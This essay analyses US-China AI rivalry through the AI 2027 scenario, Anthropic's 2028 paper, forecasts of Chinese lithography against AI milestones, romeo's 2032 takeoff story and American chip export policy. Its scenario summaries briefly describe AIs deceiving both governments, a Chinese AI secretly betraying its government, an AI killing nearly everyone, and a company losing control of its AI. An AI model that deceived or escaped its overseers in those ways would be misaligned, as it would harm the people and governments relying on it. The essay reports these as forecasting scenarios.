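In the scenario AI 2027, the press learns in October 2027 that Agent-4, which is better than any human at AI research, may be pursuing goals of its own. A committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to keep using it while the Chinese company DeepCent is two months behind. The scenario then splits into two endings.

| | Racing ending | Slowdown ending |
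| --- | --- | --- |
| Committee's decision | Keep using Agent-4 | Slow down, by six votes to four, and later shut Agent-4 down |
| American lead | Grows to three months | Gone by December 2027, regained by February 2028 |
| What China wants | A pause, for which it offers large concessions | A mutual slowdown, with war as a possible alternative |
| American response | Refuse, because the United States is winning | Tighten export controls, then race for outright victory |
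| Eventual deal | 2029, after an arms build-up | July 2028, after an arms build-up |
| Who gains from it | The AIs, which deceive both countries | The United States, because China's AI secretly betrays China |
| Outcome | AI kills nearly everyone in 2030 | Humans survive, and the Chinese government falls around 2030 |

The two governments do not agree to slow down in either ending while humans still do the negotiating. In the racing ending, the Americans refuse because they are ahead. In the slowdown ending, the two sides are level and engineers think they could monitor an agreement, but neither government fully trusts the monitoring or wants to be seen giving in. The governments reach deals only after superintelligence arrives, when the AIs are doing most of the bargaining.

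China's restraint is one of the more questionable steps in the scenario. In early 2028 China hints at nuclear war, and the American president bets, correctly, that it is bluffing or that the two sides could reach a deal before a war became nuclear. But the models of preventive war suggest that China would attack, because the fictional China has strong reason to expect a ruinous loss within months. Perhaps it holds back because a blockade of Taiwan would come too late to matter, though fear of nuclear retaliation is a simpler explanation.

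The slowdown ending of AI 2027 shows most clearly why the order of the two dates matters. OpenBrain gives up its lead to retrain a safer model, then regains it because the government has given it enough compute to have five times as much as DeepCent. By February 2028, the safer American model speeds up research 200-fold, while DeepCent's speeds it up 150-fold. If China had been making advanced chips in quantity, the United States might have lost its lead for good by pausing. Committee members who expected that would probably have voted to race.

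The AI Futures Project says it recommends neither ending. In 2026 its members published the plan they do recommend, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China make a verified deal and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, who wants development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". A delay that long could outlast the American advantage in chips. The deal would therefore have to depend on verification, since the United States might no longer have a large lead to protect it if China cheated.

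### Which steps need an early date

China's 12% share of compute is the part of the story that depends most directly on the early date. Chinese chips are about three years behind the best in 2026, and that gap can't narrow much by 2027. If the milestone came in 2040 instead, China might have no shortage of compute. It would then have less reason to merge its companies, and hawks would have less reason to want TSMC's factories out of action.

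The theft of OpenBrain's model depends less on the date than it seems to. OpenBrain has grown quickly and can keep out criminal gangs but not foreign intelligence services. More time would let it build better defences, but would also give spies more time to recruit insiders. Whenever the theft happened, the thieves would need enough chips to use the model.

Governments in the story are also unprepared. In February 2027, officials consider nationalising OpenBrain but decide it is too soon, and by the autumn each month's progress surprises them. A decade of warning would let governments test ways of monitoring data centres, but it might not remove the political obstacles, which Kokotajlo and colleagues consider the main problem.

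The crisis of October 2027 depends less on when the milestone arrives than on takeoff speed. The AI Futures Project estimates that humans alone would need about 3.5 years, or 42 months, to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher. It assumes that AI speeds up the work fivefold at the start of this step and 25-fold at the end, growing exponentially as the work advances. The time needed is then

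42 × (1 − 1/5) / (5 × ln 5) ≈ 4.2 months.

If the speed-up grew only from twofold to fivefold, the same step would take about fourteen months. A follower seven months behind would then have time to see what was happening, and both governments would have more than a few weeks to debate a pause. A milestone in 2027 followed by a slow takeoff might therefore be less dangerous than one in 2035 followed by a fast takeoff, particularly if the two countries had equal numbers of chips by 2035.

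The Project thinks the events of 2027 could plausibly unfold up to about five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from ten weeks to five years. At the slow end, AI would not surpass humans at everything until around the start of 2032, by which time the American lead in compute might already be shrinking.

Apart from its dates, *AI 2027* also assumes that one company, OpenBrain, dominates American AI, so a pause by OpenBrain mostly helps China. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026) is a variant in which two American competitors are only a month behind. OpenBrain would then fear its American rivals before it feared DeepCent, and a government that wanted a pause would have to restrain all three American companies.

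### How closely events have followed the story

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) compared the scenario's forecasts for 2025 with what happened and found that progress on the quantities it could measure ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, the superhuman coder would arrive around March 2028 instead of March 2027, and superintelligence around May 2029 instead of December 2027. China would probably still lack large numbers of domestically made advanced chips on both dates, so a delay of this size would not change most of the scenario's geopolitics.

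The score partly reflects a correction to the starting point. The AI Futures Project says it had overestimated how much AI was helping programmers in early 2025 because METR had not yet published its study on the question. By late 2025, the group thought AI was helping about as much as it had originally estimated for the start of the year. Company revenue, however, was ahead of the scenario, according to one of the graders in a discussion at Second Thoughts. Revenue matters to the rivalry because it pays for American data centres.

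When Lifland and colleagues published the scenario, their median dates for a superhuman coder ranged from 2028 to 2030. By November 2026, they thought a superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone, would probably arrive in 2027, as it does in the scenario. Their forecasts have moved closer to the scenario since they graded it.

The grading covers only 2025, before the story's Chinese leader centralises anything or his spies steal a model, so it doesn't test the geopolitical predictions. AI could advance on the story's schedule while Beijing, Washington and the companies behaved quite differently than they do in the story.

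### Anthropic's two versions of 2028

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) is closer to a policy argument than a story. Anthropic expects transformative AI, which it describes as a "country of geniuses in a data center", by 2028. In May 2026 it estimated that American models were at least several months ahead of Chinese ones. It argued that the United States and its allies might be able to "lock in a 12-24 month lead" if they acted quickly.

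They would have to stop Chinese companies from getting round export controls on American chips, either by smuggling the chips or by renting them in data centres outside China. They would also have to stop distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of a stronger American one. Anthropic says Chinese companies collect these answers through thousands of fraudulent accounts.

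In Anthropic's first scenario, American officials close off both. Chinese chipmakers stay years behind because they can't get advanced tools or have their existing ones serviced. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing, so China has to wait until 2029 or 2030 for abilities that American companies release in 2028. The United States can use its lead to bargain with Beijing over AI and trade.

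In the second scenario, export controls on chips stay leaky or are loosened. Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones, and China is faster to use them in its economy and armed forces. China can meet its own needs with American chips, which frees older chips for cheap data centres abroad.

In both scenarios, China can't make enough advanced chips of its own. The scenarios differ mainly in what the US government does, and neither covers what would follow a Chinese breakthrough in lithography or memory. Leaving this out is reasonable for 2028, when China hopes at best to make its first working chips with EUV lithography, but it would be a serious omission if transformative AI came in the late 2030s.

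The promised lead would require a large slowdown in China. If Chinese companies start seven months behind and American progress stays steady, Chinese progress would have to run at about 79% of the American pace for the gap to reach 12 months after two years, and at about 29% for it to reach 24 months. A 12-month lead seems within reach if Chinese companies depend on American chips and models as much as Anthropic believes. A 24-month lead probably also requires AI to speed up American research a great deal.

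Anthropic says China is close behind the United States in AI because of talent, evasion of the controls and distillation, but does not estimate how much each contributes. If talent matters most, closing the loopholes will add less to the American lead. Anthropic's recommendations also leave out better protection for model weights. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent steals a model and ends up two months behind despite the large American advantage in compute. One theft could therefore undo much of what the controls gained.

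Critics say export controls encourage China to build its own chip industry. Anthropic replies that Beijing started its main chip programmes years before the controls and that there is little sign that China is challenging American leadership. This is a strong answer if the decisive years are 2026 to 2028, because no extra effort could produce a complete chip industry so quickly. It is weaker if they are in the 2030s, when a few years gained by Chinese toolmakers could matter.

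A related objection is that scarcity will push Chinese companies to find methods that need less compute. Anthropic answers that researchers find such methods by running experiments, which also take compute. That seems right on average, though a single idea can take little compute to find and even less to copy.

### Whether a longer lead would make AI safer

Anthropic argues that a neck-and-neck race would weaken safety work on both sides, because companies would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. The model in *Racing to the Precipice* supports the claim about testing. In that model, a lead of 12 to 24 months leaves room for far more testing than a lead of seven months.

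Most of the evidence in the paper is about Chinese companies. As of 2025, only three of the thirteen leading Chinese AI developers had published any safety test results. When the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an American government body, used a common technique for getting round safeguards, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are a good reason to worry about Chinese models, but they don't show that a narrow lead causes carelessness. It would be better evidence if American companies tested less when Chinese models drew closer and more when Chinese models fell back.

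A leader also has to choose to give up some of its lead to work on safety. In Anthropic's first scenario, the American lead is still growing in 2028, which suggests that the companies are giving up little of it. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's managers argue that their two-month lead is too small to risk a pause. When the lead grows to three months and China asks for a pause, they see no reason to stop while they are winning.

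Anthropic thinks that talks with China would be most productive if the United States had a large advantage. The racing ending partly supports this, because China offers its best terms when it is losing. But the Americans are then least interested in accepting them. If this is realistic, a longer lead would improve the chances of a deal only if American leaders had decided in advance what they wanted in exchange for slowing down.

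Anthropic sells AI models and would benefit if governments kept chips from its Chinese competitors and stopped them from copying its products. It also has better evidence than most outsiders about attempts to distil its own models, and other American companies have condemned distillation too. Its account of distillation therefore deserves more weight than its forecast of how large a lead these policies would produce.

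Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* disputes an earlier Anthropic forecast and puts the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%. The 2028 paper allows more time, so that estimate doesn't refute it. But Anthropic's case for acting immediately is weaker the later powerful AI is expected to arrive.

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises the belief that whoever reaches something like AGI first wins, which it finds common among American policymakers and think tanks. Anthropic describes an ongoing contest with no finish line, so it rejects the literal version of that belief. Its first scenario still relies on a milder version, in which a lead in AI attracts customers, allies and researchers, who then extend the lead. In that scenario, armed forces also field new AI abilities within weeks. That is plausible for hacking tools,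 but Fearon's objection about production applies to new weapons, so a rival 12 months behind may have time to respond.

### What games could add

Wargames and tabletop exercises, in which people play governments and companies, can turn up moves that a scenario's writer would not think of. The AI Futures Project ran such exercises while writing *AI 2027*. It says the exercises and the research for the scenario forced it to be much more concrete than in ordinary discussions. Because the exercises helped shape the story, their results are not independent evidence for it.

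Organisers would have to run the same game many times to learn how an expected date affects behaviour, changing only the date or what the players believe about it. They might tell one set of players that the superhuman coder is two years away and another that it is fifteen years away, while giving each side the same chips in both games. In another version, China could become self-sufficient in chips before the milestone. The organisers could also give the American and Chinese teams different forecasts without telling either team what the other expects, a situation the formal models mostly leave out.

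Testing whether the forecast date affects players' decisions would take many games. Suppose players attacked a rival's data centres in six of ten games with a near date and in three of ten with a distant one. If the date had no effect, a difference at least that large would still arise by chance more than a third of the time. Players also know that nobody will die if they order a strike, so even a clear result would be better evidence of how dates change people's reasoning than of how often real governments would attack.

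## Scenarios in which Chinese chipmaking matures first

### The odds of this order

For China to become self-sufficient in chips before the milestone, Chinese chipmaking has to go unusually well, AI progress has to slow down, or both. To estimate the chance of this, a forecaster needs probabilities for each event across the possible periods, because the median dates alone don't show how likely it is that the milestone comes late and self-sufficiency early.

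The most careful public forecast for the chips is the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, which bases its estimates on ASML's history. The global industry took 23 years to get from its first commercial EUV consortium, in 1997, to TSMC's 5 nm production in 2020. At the same pace, China would reach that point in 2038 if its effort began with an industrial plan in 2015, or in 2044 if it began in earnest in 2021. Matching the Shenzhen prototype to test machines that ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008 gives 2037 to 2039. By the same methods, Chinese DUV machines capable of 7 nm would reach large-scale use between 2032 and 2038.

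These are only starting points for a forecast. China can go faster than ASML did by stealing its secrets and skipping its dead ends, such as early light sources that used xenon instead of tin. But Chinese suppliers have less experience than ASML's, and Chinese chipmakers prefer ASML's machines wherever they can get them, so domestic machines get less testing on real wafers.

Metaculus users expect much earlier dates. In June 2026, the 51 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will a Chinese fab have a volume production process that uses EUV* gave an 87% chance of this happening before 2033. Wording may explain part of the difference, since the question's title doesn't require the EUV machines to be Chinese. On Metaculus' *When will China manufacture extreme ultraviolet lithography equipment domestically?* (2023), the median in August 2025 was November 2027. The AI Futures Project points out that a single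 prototype might satisfy that question many years before commercial production.

The distributions in the table below are invented to illustrate the calculation. The automated coder distribution is somewhat more cautious than Halstead's August forecast, and the Chinese EUV distribution puts more weight on early dates than ASML's history would suggest.

| Period | Automated coder arrives | Volume EUV production begins in China |
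| --- | --- | --- |
| 2027–2029 | 40% | 0% |
| 2030–2032 | 25% | 10% |
| 2033–2035 | 15% | 20% |
| 2036–2038 | 10% | 30% |
| 2039–2041 | 5% | 20% |
| 2042 or later | 5% | 20% |

If the two dates are independent, each period contributes the chance that the coder arrives then, multiplied by the chance that Chinese EUV production has already begun. When both fall in the same period, either could come first, so half of those cases count. For 2036–2038, this gives 10% × (30% + 15%) = 4.5%. The periods sum to a 17% chance that the chips come first.

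If the coder's median moves three years later, from early 2031 to early 2034, every figure in its column moves down one row and the chance that Chinese EUV comes first rises to 30%. Moving Chinese EUV three years earlier has the same effect. Using the Metaculus odds for EUV (87% in 2030–2032, and assuming the rest falls in 2033–2035), the chance would be 45% even with the coder's date unchanged. The choice of EUV forecast can therefore change the result more than a three-year shift in the coder's date.

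Chinese chipmaking matures before the coder arrives in 17% of cases, and in nearly all of these the coder arrives after 2032. When the coder arrives that late, chipmaking matures first 44% of the time. A government confident that the coder will arrive by 2030 can mostly ignore this possibility, but one that expects the coder after 2032 should plan for either order.

### Why the dates are not independent

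AI can help engineers build lithography machines. EUV machines run on millions of lines of code, and the AI Futures Project thinks today's coding agents could help write that code. More powerful systems might replace some experiments with simulations or run automated laboratories, though much of the work would still have to wait for tests on real materials. Visible progress in AI can also persuade Beijing to spend more on chips.

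If AI progress is slow, Chinese engineers get less of this help and their government has less reason to hurry. If Chinese EUV comes three years later than in the table whenever the coder arrives after 2032, the chance that the chips come first falls from 17% to 10%, because this order usually requires both slow AI and fast chipmaking. Export controls could have the opposite effect. If Washington tightened them when AI progress was fast and relaxed them when it was slow, late AI would more often coincide with early Chinese chips.

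The arrival of either automated coding or mature Chinese chipmaking also affects when the other arrives. If an American company automates coding first, China may soon have a similar system to help its own chip engineers, so the American lead in compute might not last as long as ASML's history suggests. However, ASML would have the same help. If Chinese chipmaking matures first, the extra compute speeds up AI research and brings automated coding closer, which leaves China less time to build a large stock of chips.

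### A story set in the 2030s

In *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, romeo (2025) describes in detail a scenario in which Chinese chipmaking matures first. He worked on *AI 2027* but wrote this story alone, over three Sundays, and warns that it is not very well researched and that its endings are weak. After talking to experts, he moved his lithography forecasts later. The story's dates are now near his 30th percentile, so he thinks China will probably take longer.

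In the story, China pushes its companies to use domestic AI chips in 2025. After a year of bugs, they realise how far behind those chips are, and the government triples its support for the chip industry from $40 billion to $120 billion a year. By late 2027, China is mass-producing DUV machines that can make 7 nm chips. In early 2031, it is making 5 nm and 3 nm chips in volume with its own EUV machines. It then produces a larger number of advanced wafers than the West but only half as much computing power, because most Western production is at 2 nm or better.

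In this scenario, AI progress is slower than in *AI 2027*. American companies concentrate on selling products and collecting data from their users. They struggle to train AI on long, complex programming tasks because it is hard to generate good feedback at scale. In early 2030, the best systems complete eight-hour tasks 80% of the time on a realistic set of tests. The superhuman coder arrives in January 2033, about two years after Chinese EUV lithography.

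The lithography dates depend on the assumption that China moves through ASML's steps twice as fast as ASML did. ASML took 12 to 14 years to get from its test machines to 5 nm production, and halving that time gives a date of 2031 or 2032 for China. The scenario differs from the base rate for EUV in little more than this assumption.

The story's own figures give mixed support for it. By romeo's estimate, ASML spent about $30 billion on research from 2000 through 2024 and used around 300,000 employee-years. The two Chinese lithography projects in his story each spend over $10 billion a year and employ about 10,000 people. Together they would match ASML's total spending in eighteen months but would need fifteen years to match its employee-years. The staff comparison is probably the better guide, since people close to the Shenzhen project said it depended on the knowledge of former ASML engineers.

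The scenario's DUV date looks too early, because the Chinese machines planned for 2027 are few and much less capable than the scenario requires. Early 2031 would also be fast for EUV, because the light source shown in October 2026 was still weak.

The story's date for the superhuman coder is later than the AI Futures Project's recent medians for the somewhat weaker automated coder. Its early date for Chinese chips and late date for AI both favour chipmaking maturing first. With the distributions in the table, the chance that China has volume EUV by the end of 2032 and the coder arrives after that year is 3.5% (10% × 35%). The story is more useful for working out what would follow if chipmaking matured first than for judging how likely that is.

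### Whether China really pulls ahead

China's production of AI compute rises from a tenth of the West's to half in the six years before 2031. This fivefold gain means that the ratio of Chinese to Western production grows by a factor of 5^(1/6) ≈ 1.31 each year. At that rate, China would catch up in about 2.6 more years, which agrees with romeo's estimate of two and a half.

His later figures are less consistent. From early 2031 to early 2034, Chinese production grows eightfold, doubling each year, while Western production grows fourfold, or about 1.6 times a year. China's output therefore doubles relative to the West's, which would only bring it level, but in the story China has already pulled ahead. China's growth relative to the West also slows from 31% a year to 25%, even though it now uses robots to build and run its chip factories.

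The West would still own more compute when China's production catches up. At these growth rates, the West would make about 30% more compute than China over the three years, on top of its larger initial stock.

The story's prices imply that Chinese companies get 1.7 to 2.5 times as much compute each year as American companies. American companies spend two to three times as much on AI chips, but they pay $2,500 for the computing power of one Nvidia H100, while Chinese companies pay $500. Chinese and Western chip production could still be equal, but only if American companies buy 40–60% of Western output and customers in other countries buy the rest.

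Much of that price difference is profit. The same computing power costs $1,000 to manufacture in the West and $500 in China. If Washington made its suppliers sell at cost in an emergency, American companies could buy 1 to 1.5 times as much compute as Chinese ones, provided the factories could make enough. Chipmakers would have less money to develop their next products, but that might matter little if superintelligence was only a year or two away.

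### Fast and slow takeoff

The superhuman coder arrives two years after Chinese EUV but about a year before China's chip production matches the West's. In January 2033 the West still makes roughly 30% more compute a year than China. The scenario then splits into two branches, and the winner depends largely on whether superintelligence comes before or after China closes that gap.

| | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff |
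| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical breakthrough | AI that learns from far less data | AI that keeps learning while people use it |
| Superhuman coder to superintelligence | About eight months | 29 months, including delays from sabotage |
| Chip production when superintelligence arrives | West still ahead | China at least level |
| Most useful resource | Compute that companies already own | New chips, robots, researchers and wide use of AI |
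| Winner | An American company, which later loses control of its AI | China, which keeps control |

In the fast branch, the leading American company owns the equivalent of 400 million H100s. It had been using 20 million of them for its own research, and now gives 100 million to the superhuman coder. A month later its AI matches the best human researchers, and by April it has helped invent algorithms that need about a thousandth as much data. Chinese spies can copy the code, but the original system took more than six months to train on huge amounts of American user data. China can't repeat that in time, even with its growing chip production.

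The company pauses for a month or two to work out how to make the new system care about humans, then resumes because it fears that competitors have discovered or stolen the same algorithms. Two other American companies have built superhuman coders by then, so early Chinese chipmaking is not the main source of pressure.

In the slow branch, AI improves mainly by learning on the job, so the country that uses it most widely gains an advantage. China has five times as many AI researchers as the United States (twice as many after adjusting for quality) and far more robots. Its spies hear about the new method early, and several Chinese companies soon develop it themselves.

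By late 2034 the American government expects to lose and begins to sabotage Chinese AI companies more openly. This resembles the preventive action in the formal models, with the United States as the declining power. China discovers the attacks, retaliates with its own spies, and blockades Taiwan. American companies have already moved much of their chip production home, but the blockade still cuts their supply of new chips by 40%. China makes its own chips, so it loses less from a blockade than it would today.

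The blockade may contribute more to China's lead than Chinese factories do. At the story's growth rates, Chinese chip production would be less than 20% above Western production in late 2034. A 40% cut to all Western supply would make China's supply nearly twice the West's.

American sabotage may help China in this branch. Without interference, superintelligence would arrive about 18 months after the superhuman coder, in mid-2034, when the two sides are barely level in chip production. The attacks slow both countries and delay superintelligence until June 2035, while Chinese chip production keeps growing faster than American production.

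In one scenario, China develops superintelligence when the United States is four months behind. The Chinese system takes charge of nearly a billion robots, and the number of robots and amount of compute double every month, which would be a sixteenfold increase over four months. China builds defences against nuclear missiles, and the United States surrenders.

This ending moves very quickly from intelligence to industrial power. Forethought's *The industrial explosion* argues that rapid industrial growth would start later than rapid growth in AI abilities and be slower at first. AI would initially direct human workers, and fully automated robot factories would come later. In the story, China has a head start because it already owns so many robots, but four months might still not be enough to build new mines, factories and weapons.

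The story's starting point for robots is realistic. China installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than the rest of the world combined, according to CSIS's *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?*. To make 100 million a year by 2032, as it does in the story, China would have to double production every year. The spending would be less extraordinary. At the story's price of $2,000 each, the robots made in 2032 would be worth $200 billion. CSIS estimates that China's robotics market is worth $47 billion and will grow 23% a year through 2028. If that growth continued, the market would reach about $246 billion by 2032.

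The large numbers therefore depend mostly on robot prices falling from $20,000 to $2,000. SemiAnalysis' *America Is Missing The New Labor Economy* describes how this could happen as robots build more robots and each one lowers the cost of the next. But cheap robots would probably help more with putting up factory buildings than with making EUV mirrors, so they might not raise chip production as quickly as romeo assumes.

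romeo thinks a fast takeoff favours the United States because it starts with more compute, and makes any AI harder to control because everything happens so quickly. A slow one gives China time to catch up on chips and gives researchers time to make AI safe. He stresses that this is why China keeps control in his story, not because he thinks Chinese developers are inherently more careful.

Takeoff speed matters most to the rivalry when the automated coder arrives within a few years of Chinese chip production catching up. If the automated coder arrives in 2030 and Chinese chip production catches up in 2040, even a five-year takeoff would end five years before that. If both happen in the mid-2030s, a takeoff one year longer or shorter could change which country has more compute when it ends.

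### Whether a late milestone would favour China

Some writers expect China to gain the advantage if advanced AI arrives late enough. *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that Chinese investment will "swamp" Western chip production if takeoff comes after 2035. A commenter named Peter, who works on chip export policy, agreed that China could catch up significantly after 2035 but thought this much less likely before then. He added that an earlier American lead might continue after its original cause was gone, because better AI could improve Western chip designs, cooling systems and materials.

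Erich Grunewald questioned whether China was investing more, citing an industry forecast that it would spend $38 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2025, compared with about $70 billion in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan combined. The comparison probably overstates the strength of China's own toolmakers, since Chinese factories spend much of that money on foreign machines. The post's author replied that the balance could change over a decade, because the Chinese government subsidises promising projects and can wait longer for results than most Western companies. Both could be right about different periods, but spending in 2025 is weak evidence about the balance in 2040.

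Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a strategy in which China would spend about ten years catching up on chips while keeping its models within a year or two of American ones. Meanwhile, it would put its weaker AI into factories, drones and robots faster than the United States did. According to the post, this strategy fails if American models become superintelligent first. Each year that superintelligence is delayed therefore gives China more time to build chips and makes its existing factories more useful.

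China could also increase its compute before it can build good lithography machines itself. AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) estimates that the several hundred DUV machines already in China can print millions of high-end processor dies in 2026. This could narrow the compute gap at an early milestone, but memory would still be a bottleneck and the machines are foreign-made.

America's allies are also expanding their chipmaking. The Korea Herald's *Why China's EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade* reports that Samsung recently ordered about 20 EUV machines for a single factory complex and that SK Hynix has committed 11.9 trillion won (nearly $9 billion) to EUV tools. ASML makes about 70 EUV machines a year. If China made ten in its first year of volume production and doubled the number annually, it would pass ASML's present output in the fourth year. By then, ASML would have made another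 280 at its present rate, on top of the hundreds it has already shipped. Even if its machines were as good as ASML's, China would need several years after starting EUV production to reach parity in compute.

ASML will also have better machines by then. Even so, CSIS warns American officials not to celebrate too early, since nobody knows how long the contest will last.

The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that the outcome "all comes down to compute", and expects each country's share of advanced AI chips to stay about the same. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) also argues that the United States would keep an important advantage even if Chinese models became equally good, because it could use far more and better chips. If China overtook the United States in compute before the milestone was reached, the same reasoning would favour China.

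Chips may not be China's only obstacle. *China-AI forecasts*, an older essay, argues that getting rich through new technology requires stronger rule of law, and doubts that China can mount a serious challenge without it. Chinese AI has since done better than the essay suggested. But the argument may still apply to a long contest, in which China would have to invent new methods rather than copy existing ones.

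A commenter on that essay asks how much superintelligence would add to what factories and robots already do. If it makes the same machines a hundred times as productive, the first country to build it gains far more than it could from extra factories. If it only doubles their output, a country with more factories can build it later and still produce more. In *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, China has five times as many robots as the United States, so even if an American system doubled the output of US robots, they would produce only 40% as much as China's.

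## How American chip policy has followed beliefs about timing

The American government has to decide which chips can be sold to China before it knows whether the AI milestone or Chinese chip self-sufficiency will come first. Since 2022 it has banned sales of the best AI chips, planned and then dropped a worldwide licensing system, offered China a good but older chip, and then started closing the remaining routes. If officials were following forecasts, they should have changed these decisions when the expected dates changed, and preferred measures that could take effect in time.

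### Official reasons, 2022 to 2025

Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, named computing, including AI, as one of three families of technology that would be especially important "over the coming decade" (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022). He spoke three weeks before the first broad chip controls, issued in October 2022. A decade leaves time for slow measures to work, such as the limits on chipmaking equipment that those controls included alongside limits on chips.

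Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, thinks the United States imposed the October 2022 chip export controls because the National Security Council had concluded that advanced chips would drive progress in AI. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) quotes him and connects the decision to scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably with more data and computing power. That belief concerned what makes AI better rather than when it will reach a milestone. Public discussion turned to superintelligence only after OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month.

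The Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes the Commerce Department's export rules, tightened the controls a year later. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), it said it aimed to keep China from obtaining technologies that could modernise its armed forces. Brookings argues that this update and a broader rule in January 2025 were based on the belief that delaying China by a few years would let American companies reach superintelligence first. Some officials may well have believed this, but the reason they published does not depend on when, or whether, AGI arrives.

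In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, explicitly called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, which it defined as AI at least as good as humans in every cognitive domain. Even this recommendation named no date, though it didn't strictly need one, because in Han and colleagues' model, competitors have the same reason to hurry when winning is more valuable as when the race is expected to end sooner.

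The Biden administration issued two more large rules in its last weeks. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) tightened controls on chipmaking equipment that December. The AI diffusion rule followed in January 2025, requiring licences for advanced chips worldwide and restricting the export of model weights. According to the bureau's *Advanced compute resources*, the rule aimed to create secure conditions for spreading AI and gave exporters 120 days to comply with most of its requirements. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports that, as that period ended in May, the Trump administration told its officials not to enforce the rule.

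### The H200 licences and the turn of November 2026

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which is one generation behind the company's Blackwell chips. Sullivan, by then out of office, called the decision "nuts". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made the change official in January, replacing a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips up to roughly the H200's level.

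The exporter has to show that American customers will not wait longer for their chips and that production for China will not take factory capacity from them. Sales of a product to China can't exceed half of its sales in the United States. The buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and an independent American laboratory has to test samples from each shipment. The government also takes 25% of the sale price, which some critics call an illegal charge for a licence.

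Most of these conditions protect American supply. None limits how much compute China would have when a milestone arrived. If Americans had bought a million H200s, China could buy half a million, which would provide about as much computing power as the highest estimate of Huawei's output for 2026. The Bureau wrote that it wanted to maintain American technological superiority, but it described the conditions as a way to ensure that China's computing capabilities did not exceed those of the United States. A government that expected a decisive race within a few years would presumably want conditions that kept it ahead.

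Little came of the offer. Nvidia's revenue from Chinese data centres was near zero in August 2026, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, and the company later stopped selling licensed H200s.

Policy changed sharply in November, when the government issued a rule against renting advanced chips to Chinese companies through data centres in other countries. News reports had linked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to a suspected Chinese spy who was a former executive of Megaspeed. American authorities were investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company, over chip smuggling. The company denies diverting chips to China. Huang resigned on 12 November and returned eleven days later, and the government issued the rule while he was away.

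The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) explains that cloud computing had made it possible to get round the limits on chip shipments. Despite its title, the announcement contains no forecast. It calls today's hardware "super intelligence (SI) chips", where earlier rules used "AI".

National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes a rule under which a data centre anywhere in the world now triggers a licence requirement if it gives a Chinese-owned company more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, a small fraction of the 25,000 chips that trained GPT-4. The rule can also apply to chips that foreign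 data centres installed long ago. Chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil need licences too, although American companies operating there are largely exempt.

Congress was moving in the same direction. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by early December its leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence act. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress more say over exports. The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to be trackable. The Match Act would press the Netherlands, Japan and other allies to restrict chipmaking tools, and let the United States impose the limits itself if talks failed. None of the bills was law yet, but Congress has passed a defence act every year for half a century.

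An 18-month ban that began at the turn of the year would end in mid-2028, the median date that Kokotajlo forecast in April for the arrival of the automated coder. The match is probably a coincidence, but it shows a risk of fixed terms. If the forecast is right, the ban could expire in the months when chips matter most.

### Eight possible worlds

Sullivan and Tal Feldman, a Yale law student who had built AI systems for the government, argue that disputes about chip policy are mostly disputes about the future of AI. Foreign Affairs published their essay in January 2026, and Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reprints it. They ask whether AI will accelerate towards superintelligence or level off for a long time, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing for the frontier or waiting to imitate. Each question has two possible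 answers, so together they describe eight possible worlds.

| World | AI progress | Copying | China | Advice on controls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Tighten as far as officials can enforce |
| 2 | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Protect model weights, compute and talent |
| 3 | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Useful for buying time, unless China has its own chips |
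| 4 | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | None specific; spread American systems abroad |
| 5 | Levels off | Hard | Racing | Keep them, without hindering sales to other countries |
| 6 | Levels off | Hard | Not racing | Share access but keep critical parts at home |
| 7 | Levels off | Easy | Racing | Little benefit, and they may backfire |
| 8 | Levels off | Easy | Not racing | None specific; make American systems the default |

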